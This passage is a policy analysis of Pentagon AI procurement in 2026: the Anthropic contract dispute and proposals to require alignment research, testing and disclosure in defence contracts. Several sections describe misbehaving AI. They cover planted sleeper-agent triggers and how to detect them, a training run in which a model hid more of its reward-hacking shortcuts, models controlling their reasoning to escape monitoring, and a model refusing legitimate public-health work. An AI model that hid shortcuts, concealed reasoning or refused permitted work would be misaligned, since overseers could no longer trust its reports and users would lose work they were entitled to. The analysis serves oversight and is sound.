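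Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. S. 4656, the Banks–Gillibrand bill and the Coons–Reed bill will lapse unless their provisions become law before then. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, which helps Gillibrand and Coons. Committee chairs decide which bills get hearings and write the first drafts of the authorisation act. Reed and Representative Adam Smith are the senior Democrats on the two armed services committees and would normally be next in line to lead them. Reed sponsors one of the AI bills, and Smith voted for the House committee's version with the incident-reporting programme.

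Even under Democratic control, President Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. The Banks–Gillibrand bill may have the best chance because it already has a Republican sponsor and presents reporting as a defence against espionage. S. 4656 combines reporting with limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which the administration is more likely to resist. Its reporting section could pass separately, since it would work without the rest.

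The new chairs can start asking questions under existing law. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to choose, by 1 January 2027, the organisations that will lead on AI applications, and to brief the defence committees within 30 days of choosing them. The steering committee's report on advanced AI is due on 31 January.

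## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

Congress has mostly debated what AI suppliers must tell the Pentagon, but in early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over which military uses of its AI a supplier may forbid. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a person making the decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were still in court in November.

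### Two exceptions and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always contained the two exceptions. The Pentagon did not treat these exceptions as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company one of the four agreements with a $200 million ceiling.

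In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded emails and draft wording for three months. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

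Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

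Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed that wider ban. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

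### OpenAI's terms and the May agreements

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance, kept people responsible for the use of force, and allowed OpenAI to build technical safeguards. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. By OpenAI's account, it had secured much the same protections Anthropic wanted while accepting lawful use as the general rule.

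Amodei disagreed in an internal memo that reached the press, calling the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accusing OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He runs a rival company that had just lost a customer, so his judgement is not neutral. Other critics objected that limits based on existing law add little to a promise of lawful use. If a clause requires human control of weapons only where Pentagon policy does, for instance, the Pentagon can loosen the clause by changing the policy. A contract limit adds protection only if it prohibits something otherwise allowed or makes a breach easier to detect.

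In May 2026 eight other technology companies agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use". This wording sets the limit at lawful use, as Hegseth wanted, but doesn't specify what a model should do if an officer asks for something illegal. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

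### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. The older law, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. In her view the law covers covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

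Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The 2018 act mentions sabotage too, but it also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant hostile and deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her concern.

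The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling still matters because it rejected the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

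### Who decides what the military may do?

Lawyers and officials on both sides often argued about three separate questions as if they were one: who sets limits on military use, whether Claude was reliable enough for certain uses, and whether a supplier may build refusals into a model. The first is a question about government rather than alignment, and could arise just as easily over satellite photographs.

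Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, not "unelected tech executives". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He said a commander facing incoming missiles could not wait for that call. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

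The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the exceptions would have made little practical difference to it. But it still had a reason to resist, because a military that buys from eight suppliers might have to track eight different lists of forbidden uses, any of which could change when a contract is renewed.

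Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that some uses of AI could still undermine democratic values, and that existing law was a poor safeguard because surveillance law predates what AI makes possible. An official who can lawfully read one public record might use AI to combine millions of them into a file on each citizen. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

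The Pentagon's democratic argument is strong against a company that interferes with an order, but weaker against one that declines a sale. The difference is less clear once soldiers rely on systems that include a company's model, because the company could then disrupt operations by refusing to renew its contract. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to settle terms before it depends on a model, but that risk doesn't justify trying to stop other companies from doing unrelated business with the supplier.

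### Is the model reliable enough?

Anthropic also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. That would be an alignment failure if Claude had learned to gather as much information as it could, and an ordinary error otherwise.

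Evidence can settle how reliable Claude is for a given use, but not who should decide whether to use it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before the Pentagon uses it. Amodei based Anthropic's position on the company's own training and testing, though Lin's ruling gives no failure rates for either of the disputed uses. A lorry manufacturer tells an army how much its vehicle can carry, and the army may decide to overload it in an emergency. An AI company could similarly report its test results and leave the decision to the Pentagon, but Anthropic went further and forbade the uses.

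The reliability argument also weakens as models improve. Suppose a system searches the records of 10 million Americans for 100 people who are planning attacks. It finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one in 101 people flagged is a real plotter. If a better model cuts the false alarm rate to 0.001 per cent, it wrongly flags about 100 people, and about half of those flagged are real plotters.

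A better model weakens the objection that AI surveillance is unreliable but strengthens the objection that it threatens rights, because an official could monitor 10 million people more effectively. Anthropic raised both objections to surveillance, while its objection to autonomous weapons rested more on reliability. A supplier should state which kind of objection it has, so that the buyer knows whether better test results could resolve it.

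### May a supplier train a model to refuse?

Anthropic's two exceptions were only contractual. They restricted the people using the model, whereas training would have changed what the model would do. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had put into use. The version of Claude for national security customers scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitoring could not block anything.

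Models can nonetheless refuse legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. But a similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths, so a buyer has good reason to want to know about refusals in advance.

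Michael first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no such access, government lawyers argued instead that it might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version. The D.C. Circuit found this fear reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Judge Neomi Rao, also in the majority, had called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had answered that every supplier's model is a black box, and that nobody had given a concrete reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic.

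Michael was in effect worried about a sleeper agent. Lin relied partly on undisputed evidence that the Pentagon tests each model thoroughly before using it. But a planted fault like those in Anthropic's 2024 experiments can escape such tests, so the technical danger is more serious than the Pentagon's four-page memo made it seem. This isn't evidence that Anthropic intended to plant such a fault, and replacing Claude with another company's closed model would leave the same danger. Research on detecting hidden behaviour would help the Pentagon check models from all its suppliers, which makes Michael's fear one of the better arguments for military funding of alignment research.

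If a supplier says beforehand that its model will refuse a task, the buyer can test the limit, plan around it or choose another model, none of which is possible with a secret refusal. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, which does not require a bad motive, a supplier that openly trains its model to refuse an order could still be at risk if the Pentagon thinks the contract authorises that order. This could affect OpenAI more than it affected Anthropic, because OpenAI's technical safeguards can stop a task, whereas Anthropic's contract terms could not.

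### One order and three kinds of alignment

Defining alignment by what developers and operators intend works only when both want the same thing. In this dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted different things, and "aligned" could mean following the commander's orders, the law, or Anthropic's published principles.

Suppose thieves keep stealing fuel from a brigade's depot in the United States. The commander orders the brigade's AI assistant to buy phone-location records for all 40,000 people in the nearby town and list everyone who passed the depot in the past month. The assistant's developer has published a principle against mass surveillance of Americans.

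| What the assistant is aligned with | If the brigade's lawyer finds the order lawful | If the lawyer finds it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| The commander | Makes the list | Makes the list |
| The law | Makes the list | Refuses |
| The developer's principles | Refuses | Refuses |

Each reading has a weakness. An assistant that always obeys its commander would carry out even the clearly illegal orders that human soldiers have a duty to refuse. An assistant that follows the law needs someone to interpret it, and the military's own lawyers may be the only people it can ask. A developer's principles are public and can be more protective than the law, but voters did not choose them and the company can rewrite them. The legal reading has the widest appeal because the Pentagon and Anthropic both accept the law as a minimum, but it does not resolve Anthropic's objection that surveillance law is out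 of date.

The choice also changes test results. For example, a test might contain 100 orders. Twenty break the developer's principles, and ten of those are also unlawful. The other 80 raise no problem.

| Model's behaviour | Score for obeying the commander | Score for following the law | Score for following the developer's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out all 100 orders | 100 | 90 | 80 |
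| Refuses the 10 unlawful orders | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Refuses all 20 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

A contract that required a score of at least 95 for "alignment" would accept a different model under each interpretation of the word, so it would have to specify which one applied. An "all lawful uses" clause does not, because it permits the Pentagon to use the model without defining how the model should respond to an unlawful order. A model that always obeys its commander would be compatible with such a clause, and the commander would be responsible for breaking the law.

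Some behaviour is misaligned under all three readings. If the assistant secretly left a few names off the list and presented it as complete, it would deceive the commander, disobey a lawful order and hide a refusal that the developer intended it to make openly. Research on hidden goals and deception is therefore useful whichever reading a buyer prefers. The Pentagon can fund that research without first deciding whose intentions a model should follow, but it has to decide that before it can require suppliers to deliver an aligned model.

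### What a buyer can do to a supplier

Rosenblatt and Berg want the Pentagon to use its buying power to make companies do more alignment work, whereas Hegseth used that power to penalise Anthropic for its safety terms. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its two-year Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions.

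These figures come from Anthropic, and the government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring. But by then Lin had suspended the measures in her case. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It called the harm "relatively contained" and gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argued in its October petition that the court's later ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

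Suppliers have some power too. Michael was still seeking a deal the day after the designation. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model. A company with an unusually capable product can therefore refuse some terms and keep part of the government's business, but refusing is much harder when rivals offer something similar. The Pentagon found eight willing suppliers within about two months of the designation.

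The punishment may also discourage companies from sharing doubts about their models. Michael's memo counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" statements in the press as part of the risk, which weakens the possible reply that the Pentagon objected only to Anthropic's refusal and that any supplier may warn it about a weakness. Thirty-eight people working in AI told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. A supplier that finds its model unreliable for some military use might now tell only the Pentagon, or play the problem down, when a public warning would also have alerted Congress and other companies whose models might have the same fault.

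## Requiring alignment research in contracts

Rosenblatt and Berg want major Pentagon AI contracts to require suppliers to spend computing resources on interpretability, shutdown procedures that a system cannot bypass, the removal of sleeper agents, and stable long-term objectives. The proposal does not specify how much computing they must spend, who would check compliance, or what would count as success. Officials would have to settle these points, and decide whose intentions a model should follow, before writing the requirement into a contract.

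A defence contract could require a supplier to spend a set share of money or computing on alignment research, deliver a particular piece of research, provide a model that behaves well in agreed tests, or disclose how it trained and tested the model.

| Duty | What officials measure | Who could check | How a supplier could comply without useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money or computing | Dollars or chip-hours spent | Auditors who can see accounts and computing logs | Relabel research it was already doing |
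| Research product | A finished tool, dataset or experiment | Researchers outside the company | Repackage old work or choose an easy question |
| Tested behaviour | How often the model fails a test | Government or independent testers | Train the model to pass that particular test |
| Disclosure | Records of training and testing | Contract staff, with spot checks by experts | Send vague or incomplete records |

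A contract obliges a supplier to do alignment research only if it requires a share of spending to go to research or requires the supplier to deliver a research product. A supplier can pass a test or hand over its records without doing any research, although the test results or records may still help the buyer.

### Five per cent of what?

A 5 per cent share, for example, would be $10 million on an agreement with a $200 million ceiling, enough for six AI Forge projects at the $1.5 million cap. But the Pentagon may never spend up to the ceiling. If it orders only $40 million of work, 5 per cent is $2 million, enough for one project at the cap.

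A contract could require the supplier to spend $50,000 on alignment research for every $1 million the Pentagon orders. This would be fairer than a fixed sum of $10 million, under which a supplier that received $40 million would owe a quarter of it. But the research money would arrive in uneven amounts, which makes hiring hard, so the contract might also guarantee a small sum at the start.

Rosenblatt and Berg want the share provided as computing, which is harder to value than cash. Suppose a supplier sells an hour on one chip for $4 but can provide it for $1.50. At the selling price, a $2 million obligation comes to 500,000 chip-hours, or about 57 chips running for a year. At cost, it comes to 1.33 million chip-hours, or about 152 chips. If the contract did not specify which price to use, the supplier could choose the smaller amount. The contract would also need to cover staff, because the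 chips are useless without researchers to use them.

A bigger problem is that companies could relabel research they already fund. A company that spends $30 million a year on interpretability could count $10 million of it towards the requirement without changing its work. Even an honest company would struggle with some of the accounting, because training like InstructGPT's can make a model both more useful and better aligned, and nobody can say exactly how much of the cost belongs to each purpose.

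The Pentagon could count only spending above what the company spent last year. The company in this example would then have to reach $40 million, while a rival that had done nothing would need only $10 million. A company that expected the rule might also cut its research beforehand to lower its baseline. Companies' published plans are not a reliable baseline either. In November, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, that Anthropic's public roadmap of high-priority safety goals had no goal for alignment, although the company does a great deal of alignment research.

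A better solution is to count toward the requirement only work that a supplier has little reason to do for itself, such as studying how its model behaves when it receives orders through a military chain of command. Few companies have existing work of this kind that they could relabel. However, this rule would exclude general research on why training produces unintended goals, which might be more valuable.

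The closest precedent for a fixed share is the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which Congress created in 1982. Federal agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on outside research must reserve at least 3.2 per cent of it for small firms. This requirement applies to agencies rather than suppliers, and compliance is much easier to check because firms' sizes are recorded, whereas whether work counts as "alignment" depends on how it is described. Even so, GAO found in 2013 that eight of the 11 participating agencies had not consistently spent the required share between 2006 and 2011.

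The programme also shows that the same share can produce very different results. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won Air Force awards with firms that narrowly missed them. Awards for tightly specified topics made little measurable difference to a firm's later success. Awards that let firms propose their own ideas made them more likely to attract venture capital and win further military contracts. This suggests that contracts should not define the required research too narrowly, though the study measured commercial success, which a useful safety tool might not have.

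### Ordering a piece of research

Instead of requiring contractors to spend a share of contract money on alignment research, the Pentagon could require a specific result. This would work well for hidden triggers. No test can prove that a model has none, so the Pentagon couldn't enforce a duty to eliminate them, but it could require a method of searching for them and measure how well that method works.

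An outside team could test the company that supplies the model in the brigade's convoy planner by planting a different trigger in each of 20 copies of the model. One trigger might make the planner leave out flooded roads whenever an order mentions a certain unit. The company would then search all 20 copies, mixed with some clean ones, for the triggers. If it found 14 of them and raised no false alarms, its method would have a detection rate of 70 per cent.

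The Pentagon could use that figure when the company searches the real planner and finds nothing. Suppose officials had thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the planner contained a trigger. A search that misses 30 per cent of triggers would leave a chance of

(0.02 × 0.3) ÷ (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98) ≈ 0.6 per cent

The chance falls by more than two-thirds, which is useful but no guarantee. That figure also assumes that a real trigger would be as easy to find as the planted ones, and a skilled enemy would try to make it harder to find.

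Universities cannot easily do this research because it needs the weights of a closed model. The supplier could still defeat the requirement's purpose by choosing easy triggers or submitting a study it had already finished. To prevent this, an outside body such as DARPA should set the question, and outsiders should plant the triggers. The Pentagon should also pay for a properly run experiment even if the method fails, because a supplier paid only for success will ask for an easier problem.

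Contracts also need to settle who owns the research. A good search method would be far more useful if the Pentagon could apply it to every supplier's models. But *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), warns that other transaction agreements give contractors more freedom to keep the rights to technology the government has paid for. The Pentagon could ask for a licence to use the method on any model it buys, but not to share it with the supplier's competitors.

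A research requirement suits interpretability and long-term objectives better than a test does, because there is no agreed pass mark for either. With expert help, an official can judge whether a company ran the experiment it promised, but cannot yet certify that a model's objectives will be stable for five years.

### When the score improves and the model gets worse

A tested-behaviour duty is attractive because officials set a standard and let the supplier decide how to meet it, so they do not have to judge research. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks and should require vendors to take part in benchmarking before it awards a contract. A unit within the Pentagon's AI office would attack the models in red-team exercises, and officials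 would learn how to weigh the results. The memo proposes adding $10 million, equal to 5 per cent of a single $200 million contract ceiling, to an existing $10 million testing and research budget.

The danger is that a supplier improves the score without improving the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes an example. In a small training run that was not part of any model it released, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. In the results, which Cheng quotes, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

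If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In a run that penalised mentions of hacking in the reasoning, those mentions fell by 61 per cent, but the model took more shortcuts and hid four times as many. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring did not cover the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. A contract that rewarded suppliers for reducing mentions of hacking would have counted the first run as an improvement.

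The same could happen with the convoy planner if a contract allowed it to mention leaving something out in no more than one reasoning log in 100. The supplier could train the planner to stop mentioning omissions, and the flooded roads would still be missing from its plans. Testers should instead compare the plans with river records, and the supplier should never train the model on that comparison. This would measure the harm directly, although a planner that could tell when it was being tested could still behave well only then.

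Tests also go out of date. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its own written reasoning, and a model with this skill could leave out thoughts that would raise concerns. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no benchmark for it existed yet. A contract signed then with a fixed list of tests would not have covered this ability. The Pentagon should therefore be able to add tests during the contract, though suppliers will reasonably ask for notice and perhaps a higher price.

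Shutdown is the aim best suited to testing. Testers could order the planner to stop at 600 random moments, including some when it has been told that stopping would strand a convoy. If it stops every time, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it ignores fewer than one order in 200, assuming it does not detect the tests. A supplier might pass by building an external switch that cuts the planner off from its computers, without doing any research on the model. The brigade should welcome this, since the switch would also stop a misaligned planner.

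The US government recently set a condition on how developers build the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to *Flag On The Field*, a guide for contractors (Lee, 2026), the White House budget office then told agencies to put these "Unbiased AI Principles" into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, to add them to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. A supplier that falls short could lose a contract, face a claim for breach, or be sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes firms for knowingly deceiving the government to get paid.

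So the government took less than eight months to go from an order to a deadline for new buying rules, for a quality at least as hard to define as alignment. Hegseth's January strategy likewise gave the AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying. The administration would therefore find it difficult to argue that alignment is too vague for a contract. But there is no good evidence yet that the terms have made any model more truthful, and relying on staff to notice bad answers would rarely catch a hidden goal. Vague terms with heavy penalties also give officials an easy way to punish a supplier they dislike, a risk that Anthropic and its competitors now have reason to worry about.

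### Worksheets and the 110 controls

The Pentagon has already tried a mild form of disclosure. In 2021 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial firms, asked AI vendors to fill in worksheets explaining, for example, how they would prevent manipulation of a model and evaluate its performance. According to Toh and Ayoub, the unit's own review a year later found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check the answers and depended on vendors to monitor themselves. In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website.

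A stricter version would specify which training and testing records a supplier must provide, which the 2026 defence act leaves open. A named executive could also sign the records, so that a false statement would have legal consequences. Neither measure would help unless someone in the government could interpret training logs.

Defence cybersecurity shows that suppliers tend to meet requirements inconsistently when the buyer relies on their word. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information must apply 110 security controls from a NIST standard. For years they mostly vouched for their own compliance, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they were not applying the controls consistently. The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which requires formal assessments, many of them by outside assessors.

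Compliance is expensive for small suppliers. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment of the 110 controls, with the yearly confirmations that follow, would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years, on top of the cost of the controls themselves. The Pentagon began phasing CMMC into contracts only in November 2025, so it is too early to tell whether the programme has reduced theft. The programme's main lesson so far is that, without outside checks, suppliers may not do much of what their contracts require.

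Alignment does not suit the same kind of checklist. An assessor can see whether a company requires a second proof of identity at login, and there is wide agreement that it should, but no list of 110 steps would give a model the right goals. Congress has told the Pentagon to extend programmes such as CMMC with an AI security framework, which Lee calls "CMMC for AI/ML". That approach makes sense for protecting model weights. For alignment, a certificate could reasonably confirm that a supplier keeps training records and searches for hidden triggers, but it should not certify that the model is aligned.

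### Who could check the work?

The government's own testers are poorly placed to do this work. CAISI (now officially CAISSI), the obvious civilian candidate, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raises doubts about its independence. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it had not released the framework by the time of CBS News' September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge the quality of the tests.

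Independent evaluators have made more progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 on the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

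In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff much the same access as employees, with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

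People with this kind of access could properly check whether a contractor had met a research duty. Unlike an auditor who saw only the accounts, they could read the computing logs, find out whether an experiment began before the contract, and ask the researchers what they learned from it.

METR's first report under the new arrangement shows the value and limits of access. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended on them, and it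 included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Public readers therefore have to take a good deal on trust, but a defence contract could entitle cleared officials to the full report. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions mostly would not apply to these officials, because they do not compete with the company. They would still have to interpret the evidence, and METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

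Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

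A contract could address the question of authority by making access a condition, so that a supplier that withdrew access would be in breach. The Pentagon could also pay the assessors. This would meet one of the standards in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Social ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. Using two assessors from different organisations would help, as would tests that other people can repeat. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face considers repeatable tests important alongside access.

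Gyges is right about staffing. Putting six assessors in each of the eight companies that agreed in May to supply classified networks would take 48 people with rare skills. If each assessor cost $400,000 a year, a team of six would cost $2.4 million, more than the $2 million of research it was checking in the smaller example, so a full-time team makes no sense for one clause. But if assessors are already inside a company for other reasons, 20 extra days at $2,000 a day would cost $40,000, or 2 per cent of the research budget.

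### Price, bidders and bargaining power

Suppliers will try to recover the cost of the required research. If a company adds 15 per cent for overheads and profit, the Pentagon pays $2.3 million for $2 million of research or, if its budget is fixed, gets $2.3 million less of something else. Officials should therefore compare the requirement with other ways to spend the money. For example, $2.3 million would pay for one and a half AI Forge projects, with results under an open licence. Requiring the research by contract is better value only when it needs the supplier's weights, training records or staff, as searching for planted triggers does, while general theory is cheaper to buy from universities.

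A research duty could also deter some bidders. Frontier model developers could probably meet it, since they already employ alignment researchers. Firms that build military tools on someone else's model would find it much harder. A small contractor that built the convoy planner on a commercial model would not have the weights, so it could not study the model's internal activity. It would have to pass the duty on to the model's developer, which might rather lose a small customer than accept it.

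Limiting the duty to "major" contracts, as Rosenblatt and Berg suggest, would spare most small firms, but companies can arrange their sales to stay below a threshold. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) gives the example of TransDigm, which sells spare parts to the military. Between January 2017 and June 2019, TransDigm kept 95 per cent of its military contracts below the value at which it would have had to disclose its costs. That and other loopholes helped it make $20.8 million in excess profits. A threshold based on a supplier's total annual sales to the Pentagon would be harder to avoid.

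The disclosure rules that TransDigm avoided come from a 1962 law, the Truth in Negotiations Act. Where the law applies, a contractor must certify that its cost and pricing data are "accurate, complete, and current", and the government can get money back if they are not. Under a research duty, officials could use such data to see whether a supplier had charged $4 for a chip-hour that cost it $1.50.

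Companies will not have to disclose cost and pricing data for most frontier AI, because the law exempts commercial products and Congress has widened that category to include military technology that is only "of a type" the public uses. Other transaction agreements, including the four from July 2025, are also exempt. When Toh and Gledhill wrote in October 2025, the Senate's draft of the 2026 defence act would have gone further. It would have treated everything sold by "nontraditional" contractors as commercial and freed them from the accounting standards that stop firms charging the Pentagon for unrelated costs. It would also have created a testing route that relied heavily on companies' own tests. Both chambers' drafts would have raised the contract value at which disclosure begins from $2 million to $10 million.

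Supporters of these changes argue that the old rules slow purchases and that firms cannot realistically quantify intangible costs such as software development. Toh and Gledhill answer that companies track these costs anyway and can recover their compliance costs. They also cite a GAO finding that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts did not require such data, so the rules are unlikely to explain most delays. Their reply is convincing for chip-hours and salaries, but less so for a training run that serves both safety and sales, where even an honest figure would be partly a guess.

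Officials can still require research under the looser rules. They negotiate the terms of other transactions from scratch, so they can make the research a separate item with its own price and ask for cost records for it alone. Toh and Gledhill similarly want the military to negotiate access to the data it needs for meaningful testing. But the Pentagon must be willing to give up something for these terms, and it has limited leverage. As the dispute with Anthropic showed, one agreement is worth little compared with a large developer's other revenue, so a 5 per cent clause matters little whether or not it is included.

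Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could also waive the requirement if it existed only in Pentagon policy. Congress could prevent that by writing a short requirement into law. The law could leave the research questions to DARPA, which could revise them as models change.

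## Research zones on federal land

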